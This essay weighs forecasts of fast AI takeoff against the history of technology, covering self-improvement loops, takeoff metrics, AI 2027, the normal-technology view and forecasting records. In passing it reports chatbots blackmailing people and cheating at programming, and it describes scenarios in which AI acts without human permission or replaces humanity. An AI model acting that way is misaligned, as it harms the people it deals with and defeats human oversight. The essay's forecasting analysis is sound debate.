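# Is fast AI takeoff science fiction? Judging takeoff-speed forecasts against the history of technology

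## What does a forecast of fast AI takeoff claim?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Proponents of the fast-takeoff view expect that AI will soon do most AI research and that progress will accelerate so sharply that the world changes greatly within months or a few years. Proponents of the normal-technology view expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and computers did. The debate is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because "fast takeoff" combines several claims and partly because participants have measured "fast" in different ways.

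### The loop, from 1965 to 2008

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the concept of the technological singularity to this paper. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. His argument gives a reason to expect each generation of machines to improve on the last, but it doesn't establish whether a generation would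 take a day or a decade.

Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction, which critics of fast takeoff have held against the idea. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, uses an analogy with evolution to argue that takeoff would be fast. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die. Humans can simulate the outcome in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these simulations even faster would leave humans behind and build their own successors more quickly. Vinge expected this runaway to outpace every earlier technical revolution, and said he would be surprised if it started before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the forecast could fail. If engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex hardware,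 performance would level off, and the result would be very powerful computers without a runaway.

The two sides first debated at length in late 2008, in a series of blog posts by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). ("Foom" is their word for a sudden runaway.) Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. His nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his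 funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that even a good founding idea needs thousands of small insights to become a useful tool, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was missing its most important link. Better software helped the team, but it didn't change the brains doing the inventing, which have stayed the same throughout the history of technology. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no such fixed part. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) illustrates the difference with bonds. An investor who spends the interest gets a steady income, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. Yudkowsky argued that once an AI improves itself, progress should either peter out or explode, and that only an unlikely coincidence would keep it at a pace comfortable for humans.

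Much of the debate was about which past events AI takeoff resembles. Forecasters call a set of similar past events a reference class, and use it to estimate how often something happens, or how fast. Hanson's class was sudden and lasting increases in the growth rate of the whole world's capacities. The three recent examples are the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. *Foom Debate, Again* concludes from them that such events are very rare, that each has spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that better ways of sharing innovations seem to have caused them. A single machine in a basement that overtakes the world in a weekend fits that record badly. Yudkowsky preferred a different class, the origins of natural selection and of human intelligence. He complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side offers its favourite analogy and nobody has to examine how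 the new thing works. Hanson replied that the three transitions give only a weak starting estimate, but that categories economists have tested on real problems deserve more trust than categories someone has just made up.

### Self-improvement, superintelligence, transformation

The loop is only the first part of what today's forecasters claim. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims. The first, imminent self-improvement, is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically. The second, imminent superintelligence, is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task. The third, imminent transformation, is that superintelligence will remake the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet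 took decades.

Self-improvement could happen without producing superintelligence, which depends on how much improvement is possible rather than how fast it happens. *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), the best-known fast-takeoff scenario, gives an example. Suppose human researchers have been halving the cost of training a model of a given quality every year, and automated researchers then work 100 times as fast. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if human research would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, automated research runs into them after 18 to 37 days. By then the cost has fallen to between a thirtieth and a thousandth of what it was, and it stays there.

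Superintelligence could also arrive without changing daily life much for some time. Yudkowsky gave an example in an exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is for the bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save less than a day.

Transformation may not require full superintelligence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They treat rapid growth in AI capabilities, technology and industry as distinct developments, so a delay in building factories need not delay research.

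Each of Williams's claims also combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. A sceptic can grant that AI will help to build AI, surpass people at more and more tasks and change society, and still reject the words "imminent" and "quickly". Williams takes roughly that position, but concedes that no argument for it is decisive.

### Fast by what measure?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These categories are hard to apply because there is no agreed test for when a takeoff starts or ends.

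Christiano proposed in 2018 to use world output instead. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles, provided the economy does not shrink. The same ratio applies at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

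Christiano's "slow" takeoff would not be slow in the everyday sense. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. His slow takeoff therefore includes a boom with no parallel in modern economic history, followed by a far larger one. It also differs from the normal-technology view, because someone who expects change over decades may expect neither doubling. Christiano predicts a slow takeoff because he expects weaker AI to come before very powerful AI and to have large effects of its own. On this view, AI affects the economy earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

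Other forecasters measure takeoff by what AI can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on researcher Tom Davidson's model, reports that the model's central prediction is about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. In that prediction, significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

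Capabilities and output can come far apart. Here is an invented timeline in which they do:

| Year | What the best AI can do | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes most code, while people choose and interpret the experiments | 3% |
| 2 | Carries out most AI research under human direction | 3% |
| 3 | Outperforms the best human AI researchers | 3% |
| 4 | Outperforms experts at nearly every kind of mental work | 4% |

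By the end of year 4, this takeoff is nearly over in capabilities but has hardly begun in output, with the world economy only about 14 percent larger than at the start. Drug trials and power stations still take years, and a company may keep its strongest model for its own research. Yudkowsky and a believer in normal technology could both accept every figure in the right-hand column and still disagree about what happens from year 5. Yudkowsky told Christiano to expect growth of about 5 percent a year until an abrupt catastrophe, when an AI becomes able to act on the world without waiting for anybody's permission. The believer in normal technology would expect output to pick up gradually over the following decades as firms and governments reorganise.

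Conversely, steady technical progress can look sudden in the economic statistics. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part starts out tiny and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows 3 percent, the AI part barely affects total output for a long time. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when the AI part is about an eighth the size of the rest. At that point, world output is only about a quarter larger than it was four years earlier, so Christiano's test classes this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate.

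### Two statements from April 2025

*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, is the main statement of the fast-takeoff view. It is a detailed scenario, told mostly month by month, about a fictional company called OpenBrain that builds AI to speed up AI research. The scenario tracks this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would make in a week and a half without AI help, including the time for running experiments. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The multiplier then rises only to 4, because writing code is just one of the things that limit the pace of research. Over the course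 of 2027 the AIs surpass all humans at all tasks, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. They say the events of 2027 could unfold about five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In a November 2025 note, they explain that 2027 was the most likely single year in their forecasts for human-level general AI, but that their medians were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written but gives readers something specific to dispute.

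Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is the main statement of the normal-technology view. It counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, which are used across the whole economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in this group and divide its progress into stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, individuals and firms decide to adopt the products, and the use spreads as whole industries change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so use may spread slowly even when methods improve quickly, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They reject fast takeoff, and they regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as an incoherent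 idea. They still expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, with people and organisations in control of it and more and more human work consisting of that control. They offer this as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

The two groups also treat the past differently. Narayanan and Kapoor use earlier general-purpose technologies as a reference class and reason from how slowly and unevenly people adopted them. Kokotajlo and colleagues extend recent trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores through 2026, then revise them upwards to account for AI's contribution to research. They don't claim to have a good precedent for that second step. They compare their task to forecasting the course of a third world war, and add that superhuman AI departs even further from past cases.

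## Is resemblance to science fiction evidence against a forecast?

Critics who call fast takeoff science fiction can mean several things. Some mean that the idea came from novels and films, others that it sounds absurd. Some object that its supporters offer a vivid story instead of an analysis, or that they name no mechanism that would start a runaway. Others mean that nobody can test the forecast. Any one of these complaints can be right even if the rest are wrong.

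The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made most of these complaints in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and posted on his site, Idle Words. The blog Boing Boing was still recommending it ten years later, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Cegłowski's complaint about testing was that AI risk, like string theory, is fun to think about but out of reach of experiment. Judging that complaint requires forecasts with dates and known results. The other complaints concern the idea itself and how people present it.

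### Ideas that come from novels

Cegłowski called the computer that takes over the world a "staple scifi trope". Other critics link the believers' outlook to fiction. A reviewer of a book by Adam Becker described their ideas in Lawfare as a mixture of analytic philosophy and science fiction, and a writer in Arc pointed out that a science fiction author, Vinge, popularised the name "Singularity". The machine-learning researcher David Krueger listed the rules of thumb that lead people in his field to ignore warnings about AI takeover. One was that the worry came from Hollywood, which chooses premises because they are entertaining. Krueger thought many of these reactions rested on misunderstandings, and some readers complained that he had made the sceptics sound sillier than they are.

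The argument did not come from Hollywood. Good, who published it in 1965, was a mathematician. Even if it had come from a film, that would not be evidence against it. An idea's origin matters only if that origin tends to produce true ideas or false ones, and fiction does neither reliably. Yudkowsky made this point in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time, people who heard him introduce advanced AI began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Novelists and screenwriters invent events and keep the ones that make a good story, so a film about machines rebelling is not evidence about whether they will.

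The same rule applies to people who expect a fast takeoff. Reading several novels about a runaway makes one easier to picture, but it doesn't show how likely one is. *AI 2027* is also a story, and a reader who remembers OpenBrain and its rivals better than the reasons for expecting acceleration is making the mistake Yudkowsky warned about.

As a remedy, Cegłowski recommended better science fiction, by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. MIRI replied with a passage from Lem's *The Investigation* (1959), in which a character predicts that an arms race will force both sides to build ever bigger machine brains, until parliaments can no longer refuse what the machines demand. MIRI didn't claim that Lem believed this. Quoting novelists won't settle much if both sides of the debate can quote the same one.

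A better reason to distrust an idea that resembles science fiction is that exciting ideas can become widely known even when they are false. Most false ideas about the future disappear without anyone hearing of them, and those that survive usually have some other appeal, such as being exciting. Dull ideas tend to reach the public because specialists have found them useful or true. So among the ideas an ordinary person has heard of, the exciting ones will be false more often, even if excitement and truth are unrelated among ideas in general. This effect is weaker for someone who found the idea in a technical paper than for someone who found it in a film.

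### How much should the label count?

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of conversation, their case seems airtight. If you judge the arguments on their merits, which he calls the inside view, you should believe them. The outside view considers the form and setting instead. On that view, you are talking to a cult, and you should trust your experience of cults even though you can't find the flaw in the argument. He thinks AI alarm looks much the same from outside, with its promise of immortality, its urgency and its appeals for money.

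In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky described people's habit of judging an outcome less probable the less it resembles what they are used to. The habit serves them well when they hear that an egg unscrambled itself, but his examples of what people reject this way also include thinking machines. According to the LessWrong entry *absurdity heuristic*, the habit fails when a deep theory contradicts intuition, when intuition can't model the subject, and when the question is about the future, which usually looks absurd in advance. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, and refuses to think about it further.

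Resemblance to science fiction is evidence against a forecast, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The ratio is the probability of the resemblance if the forecast is true, divided by its probability if the forecast is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of radical forecasts come true, and that 60 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones sound like science fiction. The likelihood ratio is then 60 to 90, or two thirds. Of 1,000 such forecasts, 60 true ones and 810 false ones would sound like science fiction, so sounding like it lowers a forecast's probability from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

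The size of the drop depends on how often true radical forecasts sounded like fiction beforehand. With the other numbers unchanged:

| True radical forecasts that sound like fiction | Probability once the label applies |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 30% | 4% |
| 8% | 1% |

A critic who lowers the forecast's probability from 10 percent to 1 percent just because it sounds like science fiction has to believe that only about one in twelve of the radical changes that really happened sounded like fiction in advance. That is hard to believe, since those changes include powered flight and nuclear weapons. The critic may also be counting the same evidence twice. If the 10 percent is already low because the forecast is so extreme, its resemblance to science fiction adds little evidence against it, because nearly all extreme forecasts sound like that.

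Most of the doubt in this example comes from the starting figure, which is also where Williams puts it, in an argument he calls default scepticism. He argues that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Believers in imminent superintelligence predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history, within a few years, so he thinks they should start with a low probability and a heavy burden of proof. This is a much better argument than the one about novels, and it would apply equally to a forecast that no novelist had thought of. How low the starting figure should be depends on how often technology has jumped or accelerated in the past. Williams notes that many well-informed people hold the view he doubts, and that their forecasts of AI capabilities seem to have been better than those of many of their critics.

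### When the argument replaces the first impression

MIRI agreed that a weird or crankish appearance should lower one's confidence, but only until one has examined the argument. In technical terms, argument "screens off" appearance. If a man in a tinfoil hat hands you a proof about prime numbers, the hat is a good reason to expect a mistake. Once you have checked every line and found no mistake, the hat is no longer evidence against the proof, because it was only ever a clue to whether the proof would hold up.

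Resemblance to science fiction is a useful clue before one has read the argument for a forecast. Krueger pointed out that nobody has time to examine every strange claim, and that even hearing one out takes time. He thought a researcher who had seen only a few headlines might be entitled to move on, but shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect.

MIRI went further and questioned outside-view arguments in general, because people can use them against true claims as easily as against false ones. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have rejected the claim, because almost nobody in history could credibly make it. But they would also have rejected everyone else who made such a claim, and they would have been right about nearly all of them. MIRI's example of the Wright brothers has the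 same problem, because picking out the people who turned out to be right doesn't reveal how many equally confident people were wrong. MIRI's stronger point is that missing every "first" does little harm when experiments are cheap, but some misses would do too much harm. That is a good reason to prepare for an improbable event, but it doesn't make the event more probable.

The harder objection to MIRI is that hardly anyone can check an argument about takeoff the way they can check a proof. Readers can observe only that the argument *seems* sound. Cegłowski used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home through the Vermont woods, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites Alexander, who as a young man read a series of crackpot histories and found each one convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing too. Because the histories contradicted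 one another, Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his own feeling of being persuaded. Clever people have made detailed and persuasive cases for radical change before, including generations of Marxists who explained why capitalism was about to collapse.

Suppose the reader in the illustration finds the arguments convincing for 80 percent of true radical forecasts and 40 percent of false ones. Being convinced then doubles the odds, which raises the probability from 7 percent to about 13 percent. That is a real increase, but the forecast is still unlikely. A reader who goes from 7 percent to near certainty after one good essay is assuming that they are almost never convinced by arguments for false forecasts.

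A check that doesn't depend on feeling convinced can move the figure further. Cegłowski opens his talk with an example. Before the first atomic test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea sounds like pulp fiction, but the physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

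No theory of intelligence is that good, but parts of the takeoff argument can be checked against evidence. In 2016 Cegłowski argued that the AI that worked consisted of simple networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and that the only way to keep improving them was to retrain them on more data. He compared self-improvement to a surgeon operating on the part of his own brain that is good at surgery. MIRI replied, as Yudkowsky had about Engelbart, that software, unlike a brain, can redesign itself. By November 2026 there was some evidence on this point. Williams cites an assessment by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself, but it should change a sceptic's estimate. Resemblance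 to science fiction is no reason to change it, because fast takeoff sounded just as much like science fiction in 2016 as it does now.

### "Nobody can tell you how"

Some critics object more to the lack of a technical explanation than to the resemblance to science fiction. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport makes this objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He says AI companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work out how to do it. Newport calls this a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s and that lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without getting into the technical details. In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About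 Superintelligence?*, he called it a sleight of hand.

In a video clip, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, made the most general form of the complaint. She said that nobody can specify which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than people, and that if anybody could, they would already have built one. She concluded that the prediction is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

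Her colleague Olle Häggström answered in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that by this reasoning nobody should take any future technology seriously, whether or not it involves AI, because nobody has complete instructions for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Economists would have to stop forecasting growth, since they expect most of it to come from new and better technology. Häggström's main example is nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, six years before anyone built an atomic bomb, Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was reasonable and the letter to Roosevelt had no rational basis.

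Häggström is right about this argument, which also overlooks how engineers build AI. The programmers of AlphaGo, the system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, couldn't have said which moves would beat him. They set up a training process that found the moves. People often build machines that outperform them at a task without being able to describe how to do the task that well.

Still, showing that a forecast has some basis is far from showing that it is right. In the nuclear example, Szilard knew in 1933 that the process would grow if each reaction set off more than one further reaction, but he didn't know which element would do this. Physicists could then look for the number of further reactions each one set off. The self-improvement loop is a mechanism of the same kind, and the number to look for is how much of each gain feeds into the next. Häggström recommends arguing about technical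 work on that question, such as a 2025 paper by Eth and Davidson, instead of declaring the whole subject speculative. A critic who thinks the number is too small for a runaway has a serious case, but the claim that nobody has named a mechanism is harder to defend.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reviewed the scenario in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025). He complains that each of its AI systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, is more impressive than the last without any account of how the company builds it, and he compares the technical vocabulary to *Star Trek*. He also discusses one of the story's methods, in which copies of Agent-2 produce artificial training data for their own improvement. Marcus grants that artificial data has helped AI considerably in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. He doubts that it can do the same for questions such as how a 30 percent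 tariff would affect the world economy, because nobody knows how to verify the answers. This objection to a particular mechanism is much more useful than the comparison with *Star Trek*.

### Ten steps at 80 percent

Marcus's other main complaint is that *AI 2027* persuades readers more through its narrative technique than through its forecasting. He calls it a work of fiction made to look like science. When the technical path becomes unclear, he says, the story moves to the White House and describes the President's briefing. Readers learn that officials believe in Agent-3 and may not notice that nobody has explained how it works.

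A well-known reason to distrust detailed stories is that added detail can make a story easier to picture while making it less likely to be true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

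Long scenarios add many such details. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the whole story has only about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10), even though each step is likely. Marcus makes the same calculation with much lower probabilities. He supposes that the scenario depends on eight developments, gives each a 5 percent chance, which he calls generous, and gets a combined chance of about one in 26 billion.

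The result depends heavily on the assumption, which Marcus makes for simplicity, that the steps are independent. In a feedback loop, each step makes the next more likely. If AI surpasses the best human programmers, for example, it is more likely to surpass the best human AI researchers too. Suppose the first of ten steps has an 80 percent chance, and each later step has a 97 percent chance once the previous one has happened. The chance that all ten happen is then 61 percent. No one knows the right figures for *AI 2027*, but multiplying eight unconditional guesses will make almost any sequence of events look impossible, including many that have happened.

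The calculation also covers the whole story, but the forecast that matters is usually only part of it. *AI 2027* describes one path to a fast takeoff. Suppose its core claim, that automated research will sharply speed up AI progress, depends on only three of the ten steps. At 80 percent each, those three have a 51 percent chance of all happening, compared with 11 percent for all ten. Other routes to the same outcome would raise the 51 percent further. Marcus's estimate of one in 26 billion is for the scenario's darkest ending, in which AI replaces humanity with domesticated, human-like creatures. Someone can think that ending absurd and still expect a fast takeoff.

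Many of Marcus's doubts are also about dates. He argues that if AI agents that are "great" at research don't arrive by the end of 2025, everything later in the scenario will be delayed, and he recalls the promise of driverless cars for everyone by 2017. A late start would make the scenario's dates wrong, but it wouldn't make takeoff slow. If the loop begins in 2032 and finishes within a year, the fast-takeoff view will still have been right about speed.

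This defence is too easy if believers can dismiss every failed prediction as a detail, because the scenario then can't be used to test whether they are right. They need to say in advance which steps the core claim depends on. In *AI 2027*, one such step is the jump in research speed that follows the superhuman coder. If companies had such a coder for two years and their research barely sped up, that would count heavily against fast takeoff, whether or not the scenario was right about details such as who was President.

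## Can fast-takeoff forecasts be tested before takeoff happens?

Some critics of fast takeoff complain that nobody can check the forecast until it has already come true or failed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the most developed version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI built with methods like today's will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. The book is mainly about what AI will want rather than how quickly it will improve, but the same standard of evidence can apply to both.

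Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory predicting a hostile superintelligence also predict something about the weaker AI that comes before it, so that people can test the theory before a superintelligence exists. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if all its predictions concern machines that nobody has built. They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office has poisoned them. A cunning poisoner would look just as friendly as a generous person, but nobody should believe the cookies are poisoned without specific evidence.

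Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares interpret new evidence. In their book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list chatbots that blackmailed people, cheated at programming or spouted antisemitism, and treat these cases as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so a theory that AI picks up human drives predicts them at least as well. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easily companies would make them friendly, yet have always found their theory compatible with the results. If a theory predicts none of the results in advance but is found to fit all of them afterwards, those results don't support it.

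One reader replied that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today proves little. That may be right, but if the good behaviour of today's AI is no evidence about future AI, people who believe the theory can hardly cite its bad behaviour as evidence for their view.

A more general objection goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody has watched an AI take over its own development, so on this view any argument about what would follow is a guess by analogy. Hume also distrusted long chains of reasoning about practical affairs, because something unforeseen is sure to upset them. The case for fast takeoff is such a chain, running from AI that writes code to AI that does research, then to superintelligence and a transformed world.

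Hume's argument is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but not for expecting slow change. Electricity and steam engines couldn't do research, so anyone who expects AI to spread as they did is reasoning by analogy too. People also now have some experience of the first steps that fast-takeoff forecasts describe, because AI already writes code and helps with research.

### What could count against a fast takeoff?

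A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "Once AI is smart enough, it will take off within months" isn't falsifiable as it stands, because the speaker hasn't said how smart is enough. If AI hasn't taken off by 2060, the speaker can still say it isn't smart enough yet.

Other claims can be tested, but only when the predicted event is due. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet last seen in 1682 would return around 1758. Nobody could check this until the comet appeared on schedule half a century later. His prediction still deserved belief in 1705, because it followed from Newton's theory of gravity, which astronomers had already tested on the planets. Barnett and colleagues set this same condition, but a takeoff forecast can't meet it in the same way, because nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

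A forecaster can make up for part of this by predicting the steps along the way. *AI 2027* gives dated figures for how much AI speeds up research, the step its core claim depends on. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on timing, AI's misalignment and the role of government, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would end up with. So a wrong guess about research speed is much stronger evidence against the forecast than a wrong guess about those goals.

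Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff differ in how much their forecasts can be tested beforehand. Christiano expects large economic effects early, so he could be proved wrong years before takeoff. Yudkowsky expects modest growth until an abrupt catastrophe. Growth statistics can hardly test that forecast, because someone who thinks AI is a normal technology might expect the same figures.

This difference also matters to Yudkowsky and Soares' book, in which they argue that engineers will get only one try at making superintelligent AI safe, because AI can't kill everyone before a certain point and can after it. Barnett and colleagues answer that this assumes a sudden jump. They note that Microsoft is neither powerless nor able to conquer the world, and they expect AI to spend time in the same middle range, where people can observe problems and fix them. If they are right, there will be plenty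 of evidence before the most dangerous stage, but there may be very little if Yudkowsky is right. How well anyone can test a takeoff forecast in advance therefore depends partly on how fast takeoff is. A lack of early evidence is not enough to reject the most abrupt version, but it doesn't support that version either, and people who hold it have to rely on theory alone.

Vague wording is easier to fix. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the phrase precisely enough that the prediction could be proved wrong, and puts the chance of it coming true at about 6 percent. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but calls for predictions about the milestones that should come first.

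Attaching conditions to a forecast can also make it harder to prove wrong. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo founded to write *AI 2027*, announced that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than guessing how much governments will slow progress. But if a government does intervene, nobody will be able to say for certain whether the forecasts would have been right.

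### The same question for normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay that they were stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. Their sequel, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says the core of this worldview is that a long chain of causes connects better AI to its effects on society. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so people have many chances to shape the result. Narayanan and Kapoor say this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself. They call it "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost a tautology.

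If the thesis is that weak, hardly anything could count against it, and it also gives no reason to doubt a fast takeoff. Even in *AI 2027*, people deploy AI before it changes the world, though the chain is short. One of the guide's headings says that readers who leaned towards normal technology because of GPT-5, a disappointing OpenAI model of 2025, may not have understood the thesis. That is consistent, since the performance of a single model, weak or strong, would then not be evidence for or against the thesis.

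Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and expect decades of gradual change. These are stronger views, which could turn out to be false. Their original essay also predicts, more concretely, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. None of these predictions has a date. If AI transformed the economy in five years, Narayanan and Kapoor would clearly be wrong, but every year of ordinary growth fits both their view and Yudkowsky's.

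They also say that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects, and that the effects of AI over the next three to five years are "anyone's guess". Given that uncertainty, they need a good reason to expect slow change over a much longer period. Their reason is the history of earlier technologies, so their case depends more on how well that history applies to AI than on any forecast they have made.

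### Forecasts that have come due

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge did better by giving a range, predicting that the runaway would start between 2005 and 2030. It did not start before 2005, and his forecast will be wrong if it has not started by 2031.

Larger and more systematic tests began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of these concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI reached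 that level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

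Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models was likely to miss all four, so the real ratio is much smaller. The forecasters weren't cautious about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That is a reason to doubt takeoff forecasts, which predict that the trend will break. But the institute notes that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities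 or unlikely events.

Even some people who follow AI closely have continued to underestimate its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, AI could already handle longer software tasks than she had expected for the whole year. She later decided she had also been wrong to predict that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found that case more ambiguous when she checked.

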